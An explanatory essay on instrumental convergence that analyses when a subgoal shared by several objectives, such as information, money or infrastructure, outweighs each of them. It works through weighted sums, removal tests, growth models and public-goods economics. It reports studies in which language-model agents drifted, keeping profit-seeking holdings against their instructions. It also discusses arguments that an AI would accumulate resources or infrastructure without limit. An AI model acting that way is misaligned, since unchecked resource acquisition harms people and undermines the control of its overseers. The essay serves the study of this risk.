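# When a subgoal that serves many objectives outweighs each of them

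## What it means for a subgoal to outweigh the objectives it serves

An agent does most things for the sake of something else. A student takes a job to pay the rent, and a program searches a database to answer a question. Some subgoals serve a single purpose, but money, information and other people's approval help with almost any purpose, so an agent with several purposes may put more effort into getting one of these than into any of the purposes it serves. AI safety researchers study this pattern because they worry that a system might keep collecting money or influence after it no longer has a reason to.

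Suppose a software agent at a small company has 100 steps to complete five tasks: drafting next year's budget, answering a supplier's complaint, pricing a new product, planning a round of hiring and writing a report for the bank. It uses 60 steps to read the company's records and no more than ten on any one task. A careful bookkeeper might do the same, since knowing the accounts helps with all five tasks. We can't tell from the step count alone whether anything is wrong. We would also need to know how much the reading helps with the five tasks, and what the agent would do with its time if it no longer had them.

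An *objective* here is something an agent pursues for its own sake, or a task its user or designer has set it. Much of the literature calls this a *terminal goal*. A *subgoal*, or instrumental goal, is something the agent pursues because it helps to reach an objective. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, gives the example of someone who donates to charity for the sake of other people's well-being and would stop on learning that the money did no good. A *shared subgoal* helps with several objectives of the same agent, as reading the accounts does.

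In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), a donor named Alice gives money because she wants to help people, look good to her friends, and get a tax deduction. If she could have only one of these benefits, she would rather keep her money. She still gives, so the donation must be worth more to her than any one of them. Her choice is not irrational, and it is the simplest case of a subgoal that outweighs each of its objectives.

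### From many agents to one agent with many objectives

The idea that some means serve nearly every end came into AI research as a claim about different agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources. In a 2008 conference talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot that only plays chess. Space, time, matter and energy would help it play more chess, as they would help with almost any other goal.

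The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. A *convergent instrumental goal* is one that, once achieved, makes an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations. His candidates include self-preservation, better technology, resources and many kinds of information. But he noted that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own knowledge, and that an agent may do better with less knowledge if acquiring it takes enough time and effort.

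Both arguments compare agents that want different things, but the question here concerns one agent that wants several things. Omohundro touched on it when he imagined a machine that had to choose between chess and checkers. He used the case to introduce the utility function, a single scale on which an agent can rank all outcomes, and did not ask how much the machine would value resources relative to either game. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios tend to picture an agent with one overriding goal, from which all its subgoals follow, whereas evolved creatures such as humans have many values and no single utility function.

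Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes convergence mathematically by supposing that an agent's final goals are drawn at random, to represent our ignorance of them. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but limited use for it in prediction, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its goals. If we know an agent's five tasks, much of that ignorance is gone, and we can ask how a given means affects each task.

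Bostrom's definition requires only that a means improve the agent's chances of achieving its goal, however slightly. A means can therefore meet the definition even if the agent should spend only one step in a thousand on it.

### Reward, value and traces

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the *reward*. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to increase total reward over the long run. Good actions often bring no immediate reward, so most methods also estimate a *value function*, the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward. A corridor that gives no reward but leads to a room worth 10 points has a value of about 10. If an experimenter empties the room,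 the corridor's true value falls to zero at once, but the agent's estimate may stay high for a while because it is based on past visits and only new ones will correct it.

Reward corresponds to ends, and a state with high value but little reward is a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) make the same distinction in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* and show why it is hard to tell the two apart from someone's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables better, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. A helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

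Other evidence comes from language-model agents. A language model produces text and is not much of an agent by itself. In the usual arrangement, as Tarsney describes it, a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and surrounding software carries out the plan and returns the results so that the model can revise it. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) calls this a runtime loop between a model and its environment, and counts one request to the model, plus any execution that follows from it, as a step. The record of a whole run is a *trace*, or trajectory. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), a study of agents that write software, each turn of a trace contains the model's reasoning (where the software exposes it), its action, and the environment's response. A trace shows how the agent used each step, but not what it would have done under other conditions.

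### Three senses of weight

"More weight" can mean at least three things, and an agent can show any one of them without the others.

*Derived weight* is the value a subgoal has through the objectives it serves. A natural measure is the subgoal's value divided by that of the most valuable single objective. Suppose each of the company's five tasks is worth 10 points if done perfectly, and knowing the accounts raises the expected score on each from 5 to 9. Reading the accounts is then worth 20 points, twice as much as any one task. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), a framework for agents that act in a physical setting, scores plans similarly. It adds up what the subgoals contribute to several values, each multiplied by the agent's own weight for that value. It also gives less credit for repetition, so wiping a table again when it is already clean earns less than wiping it the first time.

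A subgoal that matters only because it serves other objectives stops mattering when it no longer serves them. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a man who pockets his car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, then takes them out again when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate. In the essay's simple decision system, only final outcomes have utilities, and an action's value is calculated from the probabilities of the outcomes it leads to. Giving penicillin to a sister with pneumonia scores 0.9 because she then lives with probability 0.9, while withholding it scores 0.3. If the beliefs about what penicillin does were reversed, its value would reverse too, with no change in what anyone ultimately cares about.

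Derived weight is not a craving, which is why Bostrom dislikes the word "drive". He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent subgoal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with most other plans, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

*Budget share* is the fraction of an agent's steps, tokens, time or money that goes to the subgoal. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) For the company's agent it is 60 out of 100, or 0.6. This is the easiest of the three to measure, but it depends on the unit. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines a run's trajectory to include both the text the model writes and the text the environment sends back. If a search request takes 30 tokens to write and returns a document of 5,000, an agent that uses a tenth of its steps for searches may fill most of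 its trajectory with them. Someone also has to decide which actions count as gathering information. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* used 45 purpose-built parsers to sort 184 distinct patterns of action, because agent programs record the same kind of action in different ways.

A subgoal can have a large derived weight but use little of the budget, or the reverse. An agent that needs a password before it can start any of its five tasks may get it in one step, though the password is worth as much as all five tasks together. Another agent may need fifty steps to collect a little background information that improves each task slightly. Collecting it can still be sensible if the agent has no better use for the steps.

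A subgoal has *independent weight* if an agent is still motivated to pursue it after the objectives it served are met or cancelled, or after it stops helping with them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the process that produces this weight *intrinsification*, and its main example is money. People are not born wanting money, but they learn that having it tends to coincide with getting what they want, and some end up wanting more of it with nothing in mind to buy. The paper argues that the same could happen to an AI system trained by reinforcement learning if certain conditions often coincide with success. A subgoal shared by several tasks seems a likely candidate for intrinsification, since it accompanies success at any of them.

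*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* offers a more mundane explanation, in which a subgoal is a shortcut in computation. If B nearly always leads to C, a planner can aim at B without working through the consequences each time. If B stops leading to C and the planner does not notice, it will keep aiming at B. To an observer, this looks just like wanting B for its own sake.

### Taking the objectives away

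We can find a subgoal's independent weight only by changing the agent's situation. A *removal test* takes away the objectives, or their link to the subgoal, and measures how strongly the agent still pursues the subgoal as a fraction of how strongly it did before. Psychologists have long run such tests on animals, for instance by spoiling the food that a rat has learned to work for.

Suppose the company cancels all five tasks and leaves its agent running. The agent had been spending 60 of every 100 steps reading records. If it spends none of the next 100 steps reading, the ratio of reading after the cancellation to reading before it is 0/60, and all the weight on reading was derived from the tasks, however large its share of the budget had been. If it spends 45 steps reading, the ratio is 45/60, and three quarters of the pursuit survives. Information suits this test well because, as Bostrom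 notes, information that will never affect any decision has a value of exactly zero in the standard formal model. A planner that has no decisions left to make and doesn't value knowledge for its own sake therefore has no reason to keep reading.

A ratio of three quarters does not mean that three quarters of the original *value* was independent, because behaviour changes in jumps. If the only alternative to reading is sitting idle, even the faintest preference for reading can fill all 100 steps, so a good test offers the agent something else worth doing. The remaining steps also don't all count as independent weight. An agent that expects new tasks tomorrow has a good reason to keep learning the accounts today. An agent may also doubt that its work is over. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only objective is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check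 repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. If checking has no downside for the agent, even a minute chance of error is enough to keep it going. Its pursuit of resources continues after the task appears complete, but still derives entirely from the paperclip objective.

Slow learning can mislead in the same direction. An agent with outdated value estimates will visit the empty room for a while and then stop. If the agent spent 45 of the first hundred steps after cancellation reading and five of the next hundred, that would suggest such a lag, while 45 in every hundred would suggest something more lasting.

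Ward and colleagues propose a related test that answers a different question. They guarantee an outcome whatever the agent does, and check whether the agent changes its behaviour. When a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues infer that getting an ambulance there was a purpose of the first answer. The test identifies an agent's reasons but doesn't distinguish means from ends. A robot that needs beans to make coffee will skip the trip to the shop if the beans are sure to arrive anyway, and so will a robot that just likes to have beans. To tell them apart, one has to remove the need for coffee, without guaranteeing the beans, and see whether the robot still goes to the shop.

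In the standard version of the video game CoinRun, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, so a player gets it by running there. Researchers whose work Ward and colleagues discuss broke this link between means and end by training an agent on the standard version and then moving the coin, even to a spot directly in front of the agent. The agent kept running to the end, while agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin. The first agent's pursuit of the far wall therefore did not depend on the coin. Reaching the wall was a means to the coin for the game's designers, but it may never have been one for the agent, which may have learned to reach the wall from the start without ever having the coin as an objective. A removal test on the trained agent cannot distinguish this history from one in which the agent first pursued the wall as a means to the coin.

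Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) came close to running a removal test on language-model agents in *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift. Their agent managed a simulated stock portfolio. The researchers told it that low carbon emissions were the real goal, but that it should pursue profit first, as an intermediate step, until the fund reached a certain size. They fixed in advance when the fund would reach that size, then watched ten more rounds of trading. They scored two ways the agent could keep pursuing profit: failing to put available money into low-emission stocks, and failing to sell the profitable, polluting stocks it already held. The results varied a great deal between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs. Across the models, failure to sell was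 more common than failure to buy.

Arike and colleagues doubt that the weaker models came to value profit. When they replaced the agent's own messages from the profit phase with random strings, the agents tended to keep producing nonsense, and the more of it they had seen, the more they produced. This is evidence that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier turns, though Arike and colleagues consider it only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Such copying would produce a high ratio in a removal test even if the model placed no value on the means.

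*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, from 2025, with emissions as the temporary goal and profit as the real one. These models consistently recognised when to switch, and most drifted little afterwards, with Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the notable exceptions. In a harder version, each model took over a long run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Most put new money into profitable stocks but kept the green ones they had inherited, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. Only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift. The other models would seem to have dropped the old subgoal if only their purchases were counted, but their holdings still reflected it. A removal test therefore has to state in advance whether it counts purchases or holdings as pursuit. In both studies, the temporary goal came from the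 prompt and served a single objective. A subgoal that an agent finds for itself and that serves five tasks is harder to test.

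## The arithmetic of a means shared by several objectives

Suppose an agent has n objectives, and success at objective i is worth wᵢ to it. A subgoal raises the chance of that success by cᵢ. Through objective i alone the subgoal is worth wᵢcᵢ, and if success at one objective doesn't change what success at another is worth, the terms add up:

value of the subgoal = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

If a subgoal raises the chance of each of ten objectives by 0.3, and each objective has weight 0.1, then each adds 0.03 to the subgoal's weight. Together they add 0.3, three times the weight of any one objective. When all n weights are equal, the subgoal outweighs each objective exactly when the increases in chance, cᵢ, add up to more than 1. Their average must therefore exceed 1/n, which is a half for two objectives and a tenth for ten.

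If one objective instead has a weight of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, with c still at 0.3, the subgoal is again worth 0.3 (0.18 from the large objective and 0.12 from the four small ones), but that is only half the weight of the largest objective. A subgoal that helps every objective equally outweighs the largest only when c is greater than that objective's share of the total weight, which is 0.6 here and was 0.1 before. An agent with one dominant purpose and a dozen minor ones therefore behaves much like an agent with a single purpose.

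No cᵢ can exceed 1, so a subgoal can never be worth more than all the objectives put together. A password the agent needs to start every one of its tasks reaches this limit. The limit is ten times the value of the largest objective in the first example and only 1.67 times in the second. An agent that values a means above the total of its objectives either has miscalculated or wants the means for its own sake.

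Philosophers who study reasons for action use the same product. In *Ends to Means*, Bedke (2017) calculates the weight of a reason to use some means by multiplying the weight of the end by the amount the means raises the end's probability. He imagines an agent with two ends who can take action A or action B. A raises the probability of each end by 0.5, while B raises the first end's by 0.5 and the second's by 0.99. If each end has a weight of 1, the products sum to 1 for A and 1.49 for B. But B lacks some further feature that a stricter theory might require of a proper means to the second end, so that theory would favour A. Bedke thinks this is the wrong result, because the ends are what ultimately matter and B does more for them.

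### What the sum takes for granted

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends the result from single successes to whole courses of action. It proves that if an agent's reward is a weighted sum of components, the value of any action is the same weighted sum of its values for each component. The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The equality holds for one fixed policy, so the value for each component has to assume the same future behaviour.

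The cᵢ must also reflect what the agent will actually do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses a case from Jackson and Pargetter in which Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can't do so unless he accepts the commission. He is very unlikely to write the review even if he accepts, so accepting does little to get the book reviewed. Similarly, reading the company's accounts doesn't help a software agent with its five tasks if the reading uses up its whole budget of steps.

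Objectives may also depend on each other. Do, Benton and colleagues, who work on automated planning, point out that earlier planners added up the worth of separate goals as if the goals were independent, which many real problems don't allow. Suppose reading the accounts raises the chance of finishing the company's budget from 0.5 to 0.9, and does the same for the report to the bank. If each document is worth 10 by itself, the reading is worth 8. If the two are worth 20 together and nothing apart, the chance of having both rises from 0.25 to 0.81, and the reading is worth 11.2. If either document would do and the second adds nothing, the chance of having at least one rises from 0.75 to 0.99, and the reading is worth only 2.4. (All three figures treat the two successes as statistically independent.)

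Some designers don't want a plain sum, because a subgoal that serves enough minor objectives can outweigh the most important objective while doing nothing for it. For example, if c is 0.4, twenty objectives of 0.1 each give the subgoal 0.8, more than a main objective of 0.6. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this as a fault, because low-priority subtasks with large enough rewards can override high-priority ones. Its method transforms the subtasks before adding them so that the sum respects a fixed order of priority, and a subgoal then can't outweigh the main objective just because many minor objectives share it.

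### Means that every objective can use at once

Adding the terms also assumes that using the means for one objective leaves just as much of it for the others. In economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, a good is *rival* if one person's use of it reduces what others can use, and *non-rival* if it doesn't. Two people can't eat the same grain of rice, but both can enjoy the same Bruckner symphony. Paul Samuelson based his 1954 definition of a "collective consumption good" on non-rivalry. The same distinction applies within a single agent, with objectives in place of people.

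If a unit of some means is worth v to each of n objectives, it is worth n times v when all of them can use it and v when only one can. Econlib's *Which Goods Should Be Public* draws the same distinction between goods. People's shares of a purely private good add up to the total supply, whereas everyone has the whole supply of a purely public good.

Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount of a public good follows from this. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of lecture notes, derives it for Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. The flat is the right size when the total amount of other consumption the two would give up for a little more space equals the cost of that space. If Cecil would pay 60 for another square metre, Dorothy would pay 50 and the metre costs 100, they should take it, though neither would take it alone. The same rule covers private goods. As Econlib's *Pure and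 Impure Public Goods* observes, other people place no value on your bread, so the sum has only one nonzero term.

A single plan often involves both rival and non-rival means. *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) describes a truck that starts at location A with three packages, when four other locations each need one. A delivery to C is worth 100 and a delivery to D is worth 300. The drive from A to C costs 90, and the drive on from C to D costs 200. Because the first drive serves both deliveries, together they are worth 400 and cost 290, a gain of 110. If each delivery were charged for all the driving it needs on this route, each would gain only 10 (100 − 90 for C and 300 − 290 for D). The drive is non-rival, but the packages are rival, since a package left at C can't also go to D. The best plan delivers to C, D and E and leaves out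 B, where a delivery is worth only 50.

Money resembles the packages because a dollar spent on one task is gone for the others. It can still outweigh any single objective, because a large enough sum can pay for several. Keeping it uncommitted also helps when the agent doesn't yet know which task will need it. Suppose exactly one of the company's five tasks will run into trouble, each is equally likely to do so, and ten spare steps would then save 5 points. Ten steps reserved in advance for one task are worth 1 point on average, while ten uncommitted steps are worth 5, because the agent can give them to whichever task needs them. The five expected values add up here because only one task will need the steps. If all five tasks ran into trouble at once, the ten steps would still save only 5 points.

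### When each task has to pay for itself

An agent can also give a shared subgoal too little weight. Suppose a test uses resources worth 1 unit and is worth 0.4 units to each of five tasks. A planner that considers the tasks together values the test at 2 units, runs it, and gains 1 unit overall, while a planner that takes the tasks one at a time compares 0.4 with 1 for each task and never runs it.

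Economists know this problem from public goods. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. But if only one of them pays, that person loses 50 while the other gains 100 without paying. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and they get no station. Adam Smith had already argued that government has a duty to provide public works that greatly benefit a society but whose profit could never repay an individual who built them.

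Bob and Sally fail to get the station because each would rather the other paid. The agent with five tasks has no such conflict, but it fails because, when it evaluates the subgoal for one task, it leaves out the benefit to the other four. A government that wants to charge people according to their gains has to find out what those are, and people have a reason to understate them. An agent that plans all of its own tasks can add up the benefits. The difficulty might return if a company gave each task to a separate program with its own budget.

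Separate accounts can also lead the agent to spend too much. If the test cost 0.3, it would be worth buying for each task alone. Unless the tasks shared the result, the agent would buy the same test five times, spending 1.5 instead of 0.3. Its records would then show a large share of the budget going to information, although a joint planner would have spent much less on it.

### What lowers the sum

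With most means, each additional amount helps an agent less than the one before. In the running example, 60 steps of reading raised the expected score on each of the company's five tasks from 5 to about 9 points out of 10. Suppose the first ten steps add 2 points to each score and each further ten add half as much as the ten before.

| Steps of reading | Points added per task | Points added over five tasks | Points added over ten tasks |
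|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 11–20 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 21–30 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 31–40 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 41–50 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 51–60 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

The reading is still worth almost 20 points in all, but if ten steps of drafting would add 2 points to one of the tasks, the agent should stop reading after 30 steps. Its last 30 steps of reading add about 2.2 points, while 30 steps of drafting would add 6. So a subgoal can deserve more weight than any objective and still take up too much of the budget. Doubling the number of tasks doubles every entry in the sum, but it justifies only ten more steps of reading.

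A good substitute also lowers the sum. Maguire and Snedegar (2020), in *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, describe a button that gives Bill two vaccines against the same disease, each fully effective. The delivery of each vaccine is a reason to press the button, but the two reasons together are no stronger than either alone. Similarly, if the company's accountant could raise each task from 5 to 8 points by answering a quick question, reading the accounts would add only another 1 point per task. The value of reading them would fall from 20 to 5, less than that of a single task.

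This makes the choice of baseline important, because cᵢ is always a rise in probability from some baseline. Bedke measures from the worst available action. In his example, a writer has a 0.75 chance of finishing a paper by staying at home, 0.5 by going to the park and 0.25 by going to the cinema. Staying at home has a c of 0.5, and going to the park has a c of 0.25. Bedke rejects baselines that average in the better options, because they can imply that going to the park is not a means to finishing the paper. That seems right if we want to know what counts as a means. But the next-best option is the better baseline for deciding how much to give up for a means. If the writer could go to the park, they should give up no more for a day at home than an extra 0.25 chance of finishing is worth.

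Finally, the sum leaves out cost. Benton and colleagues judge a plan by its *net benefit*, the total worth of the goals it reaches minus the total cost of its actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on instrumental rationality, someone ought to take a job in Alaska, but the flight would cost more than the job pays. Although flying would certainly get them there, they should take the free passage on a merchant ship instead. An agent with a fixed number of steps should compare subgoals by value per step. A subgoal worth 3 points that takes one step should come before one worth 20 points that takes 50.

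### Counting the same value twice

Suppose an agent needs a password to open the accounts, needs the accounts to find last year's spending, and needs that figure to write a budget worth 10 points. The budget is impossible without all three steps, so each step by itself is worth 10, but together they are still worth 10, not 30. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the world as a web of causes and effects in which an event's instrumental value depends on what it leads to. It warns that adding up instrumental values across the web gives no meaningful total, because some of the value may be counted more than once. One possible safeguard is to treat terminal and instrumental values as separate data types, as the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* does, like integers and floating-point numbers in a programming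 language that never converts one into the other.

The warning against double counting doesn't apply to a means that serves two distinct ends. Maguire and Snedegar consider a trip to a shop where you can buy doughnuts, some to eat yourself and some to give to your mother. Buying them matters only because you can then eat them and give them away, so listing all three as separate benefits counts the same benefits more than once. But the trip does count twice, once for you and once for your mother. If she calls to say she doesn't want a doughnut, only your own benefit remains. In the weighted sum, each objective gets one term, however many steps lead to it.

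Passing value back one link at a time can cause a different error. In Ryan Millsap's example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kenny wants to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display. Baking a loaf is a means to the display, and baking a giant loaf is one way to bake a loaf. But the giant loaf would use all the flour and leave none for the cake. Bedke avoids this error by calculating the weight of every action directly from the ends. According to Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, any competent agent must be able to take an early step without ruining a later one.

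Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show how overcounting can paralyse an agent that learns a separate value function for each objective and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum. Suppose two goals are worth 1 each and the run ends when the agent reaches either. Each step of delay reduces a reward to 0.9 of its value, so going to a goal now is worth 1 and waiting one step is really worth 0.9. But each value function is calculated as if the agent will go to that function's own goal after the wait, so each gives waiting a value of 0.9, and the sum is 1.8. The agent therefore waits, and because it then faces the same choice, it waits forever. Waiting keeps both goals within reach, which makes it look like a shared subgoal worth more than either. The ceiling from the start of this section wouldn't reveal the error, since 1.8 is less than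 the combined weight of 2. When objectives exclude each other, the true ceiling is the value of the best combination the agent can achieve, which here is 1.

Laroche and colleagues observed the same thing in Pac-Boy, a simple maze game with fruit to collect and two ghosts to avoid. With one value function per possible fruit and the same 0.9 discount, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. A stronger discount of 0.4 made it head for nearby fruit and play almost perfectly, but it then coped badly with noise in the rewards. The more general remedy is to calculate every objective's value for the policy the whole agent will follow, as the decomposition theorem requires. Agents trained this way also played almost perfectly at 0.9 and coped better with noise. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* uses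 a similar remedy and traces the problem to Russell and Zimdars, who called it the "illusion of control" in 2003.

### Would an AI with many goals want infrastructure?

In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare three deliberately unrealistic goals an AI might have: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping a reward button pressed. Factories would help with all three, by producing computers, diamonds, or walls and weapons to guard the button. They argue that a realistic AI would have many strange goals, and at least one of them would probably benefit from large-scale infrastructure, so the AI would probably want to build a lot of it.

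The first step is sound if the goals are varied enough. If each goal has a 20% chance of benefiting from factories, independently of the others, then an agent with one goal has a 20% chance of wanting them, and an agent with twenty goals has a 99% chance. But the average value of factories to the agent doesn't increase with the number of goals. Suppose the goals have equal weights that add up to 1, and factories add 0.5 to the chance of success at any goal they help. With one goal, factories have a 20% chance of being worth 0.5, which is 0.1 on average. With twenty goals, an average of four benefit and each contributes 0.025, so the average is again 0.1. If the only goal that benefits has a weight of 0.01, factories can't be worth more than 0.01 to the agent.

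Yudkowsky and Soares have a reply that doesn't depend on the size of the weight. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they point out that a diver fights for oxygen when the supply fails but doesn't hoard it afterwards, whereas many people would accept more wealth almost without limit. A set of preferences with even one insatiable preference is insatiable as a whole. Once the agent has satisfied its other goals, further resources add to the sum only through the insatiable one, so the agent has reason to spend whatever is left on it. A goal with a weight of 0.01 could then take nearly the whole budget.

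This is a good argument that a small derived weight is compatible with a very large budget share, but it assumes that no other goal counts against the factories. If the same agent gives a weight of 0.05 to leaving forests alone, and factories would destroy them, that term in the sum is negative and could outweigh the 0.01. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect concern for humans to protect us in this way. They note that many people care about chimpanzees and try to protect them, yet chimpanzees are endangered because humans also want land and wood.

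Infrastructure is also only partly a shared means. General engineering knowledge is non-rival and would serve all three example goals at once, but factory capacity is rival, because an hour spent making computers to calculate pi is not available for making diamonds. Even a road becomes rival when it is congested, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on public goods. Tarsney's doubt about ranking options by power also applies, because we may be unable to say which of two building programmes an agent would prefer if we don't know its goals. The argument gives a reason to expect some infrastructure, but how much depends on the weights, on how quickly the benefits level off, and on how long the agent can let its factories build more factories before it needs their output.

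## How much of a budget goes to means before any is spent on ends

Some means produce more of themselves. Money earns interest, and a factory can make the machines for a second factory. The weighted sum gives the value of such a means, but not how long an agent should keep building it before turning to its objectives. A simple growth model does give that, and under some conditions the agent should spend nearly the whole budget on means first.

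### Build first, spend last

Let K be an agent's capacity, meaning the amount of work it can do in one period. The agent invests a share s of its work in further capacity and spends the rest on its objectives, until everything stops at time T:

growth of K per period = g × s × K

value gained per period = (1 − s) × K

Suppose τ periods remain. One unit of work spent on the objectives yields 1 point. The same unit, if invested, creates g units of new capacity, which yield gτ points if the agent spends all their output on the objectives until the end. Investing is therefore better whenever more than 1/g periods remain. (With much more time than that, new capacity is worth even more than gτ, because the agent can reinvest its output.) The same comparison applies to every unit of work, so splitting the work never helps. The agent does best by investing everything until 1/g periods remain and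 then spending everything on the objectives.

If g is 0.5 and T is 20, the agent spends the first 18 periods on means and the last 2 on ends. Starting with a capacity of 1, it builds up to about 8,100 and then gains about 16,200 points in the last two periods. If it had spent everything on ends from the start, it would have gained 20. The exact timing of the switch matters much less, since switching one period too early still gains about 14,700 points and switching one period too late gains about 13,400.

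The formula 1/g doesn't depend on the objectives. Doubling their value would double both sides of the comparison and leave the time of the switch unchanged. An agent with a single objective would also build for 18 periods. A budget share of 0.9 is therefore not evidence that several objectives share the means or that anything is wrong.

This holds only if the agent can always use more work. Suppose instead that the agent has a fixed amount of work to do and wants to finish as soon as possible. With g at 0.5, the fastest way to do a job of 10 units is to build for 3.2 periods and then work for 2. Five such jobs, 50 units in all, take 6.4 periods of building and the same 2 periods of work. The number of objectives now matters, but five times as many jobs only doubles the time spent on means. For a job of 2 units or less, the fastest plan includes no building. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental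 Divergence*, describes an agent of this sort, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own thinking would only delay the milk.

### The risk of being stopped

An agent may care less about later results, or someone may stop it before the deadline. A constant rate r can represent either. A point gained u periods from now counts as e^(−ru) points, because the agent discounts it or because that is the chance that the agent will still be running. A unit of capacity with τ periods left is then worth (1 − e^(−rτ))/r points instead of τ. Multiplying this by g and setting the result equal to 1 gives the time left at the switch:

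τ = −ln(1 − r/g)/r

If r is equal to g or greater, new capacity can never repay its cost and the agent should invest nothing. For g = 0.5 and T = 20 the results are:

| Rate r | Periods left at the switch | Share of the 20 periods that goes to means | Total value relative to spending from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 90% | 810 times |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 89% | 280 times |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 85% | 18 times |
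| 0.4 | 4.0 | 80% | 4 times |
| 0.49 | 8.0 | 60% | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 or more | 20 | 0% | the same |

The advantage of building first falls steeply as r rises, but the share of the budget spent on the means barely changes until r is close to g. At a rate of 0.49, the agent still spends 60% of its time on the means, although this improves its total by only about a tenth.

If r is a risk of being stopped, the agent in the row for 0.3 builds for 16.9 periods and has about a 0.6% chance of still running at the end of them. In more than 99 runs out of 100, someone stops the agent before it has done anything for its objectives. An observer who saw only those runs might conclude that it wanted capacity for its own sake, although it was following the plan with the highest expected value. The plan's expected value is so high because capacity has grown almost 4,800-fold in the rare runs that reach the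 switch.

### Turnpikes and wasps

*Turnpike theory* in economics describes plans of this kind. In many models of economic growth with a distant horizon, the best plan stays close to the path of fastest growth for most of the time and turns towards the desired final mix of goods only near the end, much as a driver on a long journey takes the motorway even though neither home nor destination lies on it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) cites the theory as an earlier study of how behaviour converges. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly distinguishes an instrumental phase from a spending phase.

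Biologists have studied this question in insects whose colonies live for a single season, such as some wasps. Workers make the colony grow, but only new queens and males carry its genes into the next year. In 1976 Macevicz and Oster modelled how a colony should divide its resources between the two groups. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007) calls their prediction a "bang-bang" strategy, in which the colony raises only workers and then only queens and males. A thesis, *Optimal time--energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, puts the switch at about one generation before the season ends and gives constant returns to scale as the condition for it.

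According to *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, several species instead raise workers and reproductives at the same time, which biologists usually explain as a hedge against seasons of uncertain length or food supply. A colony that has produced no queens before an early frost leaves no descendants, however many workers it has.

Diminishing returns to spending also replace the sudden switch with a gradual one. If each doubling of the work spent on objectives adds the same value, the first units are worth so much that the agent should always spend something on objectives. With no discounting, the best plan spends a fraction 1/(gτ) of capacity on them when τ periods remain. In the example with 20 periods, this is 10% at the start, 20% at the halfway point, 40% with five periods left, and everything in the last two. Averaged over the periods, the agent now puts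 67% of its work into the means instead of 90%.

### When to stop gathering information

Information can also help an agent with everything it does later, so it belongs early in a plan. But it doesn't usually multiply as capital does, and each observation tends to add less than the one before.

Tarsney discusses Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. This is because the agent can always act as it would have without the information. A sound planner therefore stops gathering information only when the next observation is worth less than the resources it would use.

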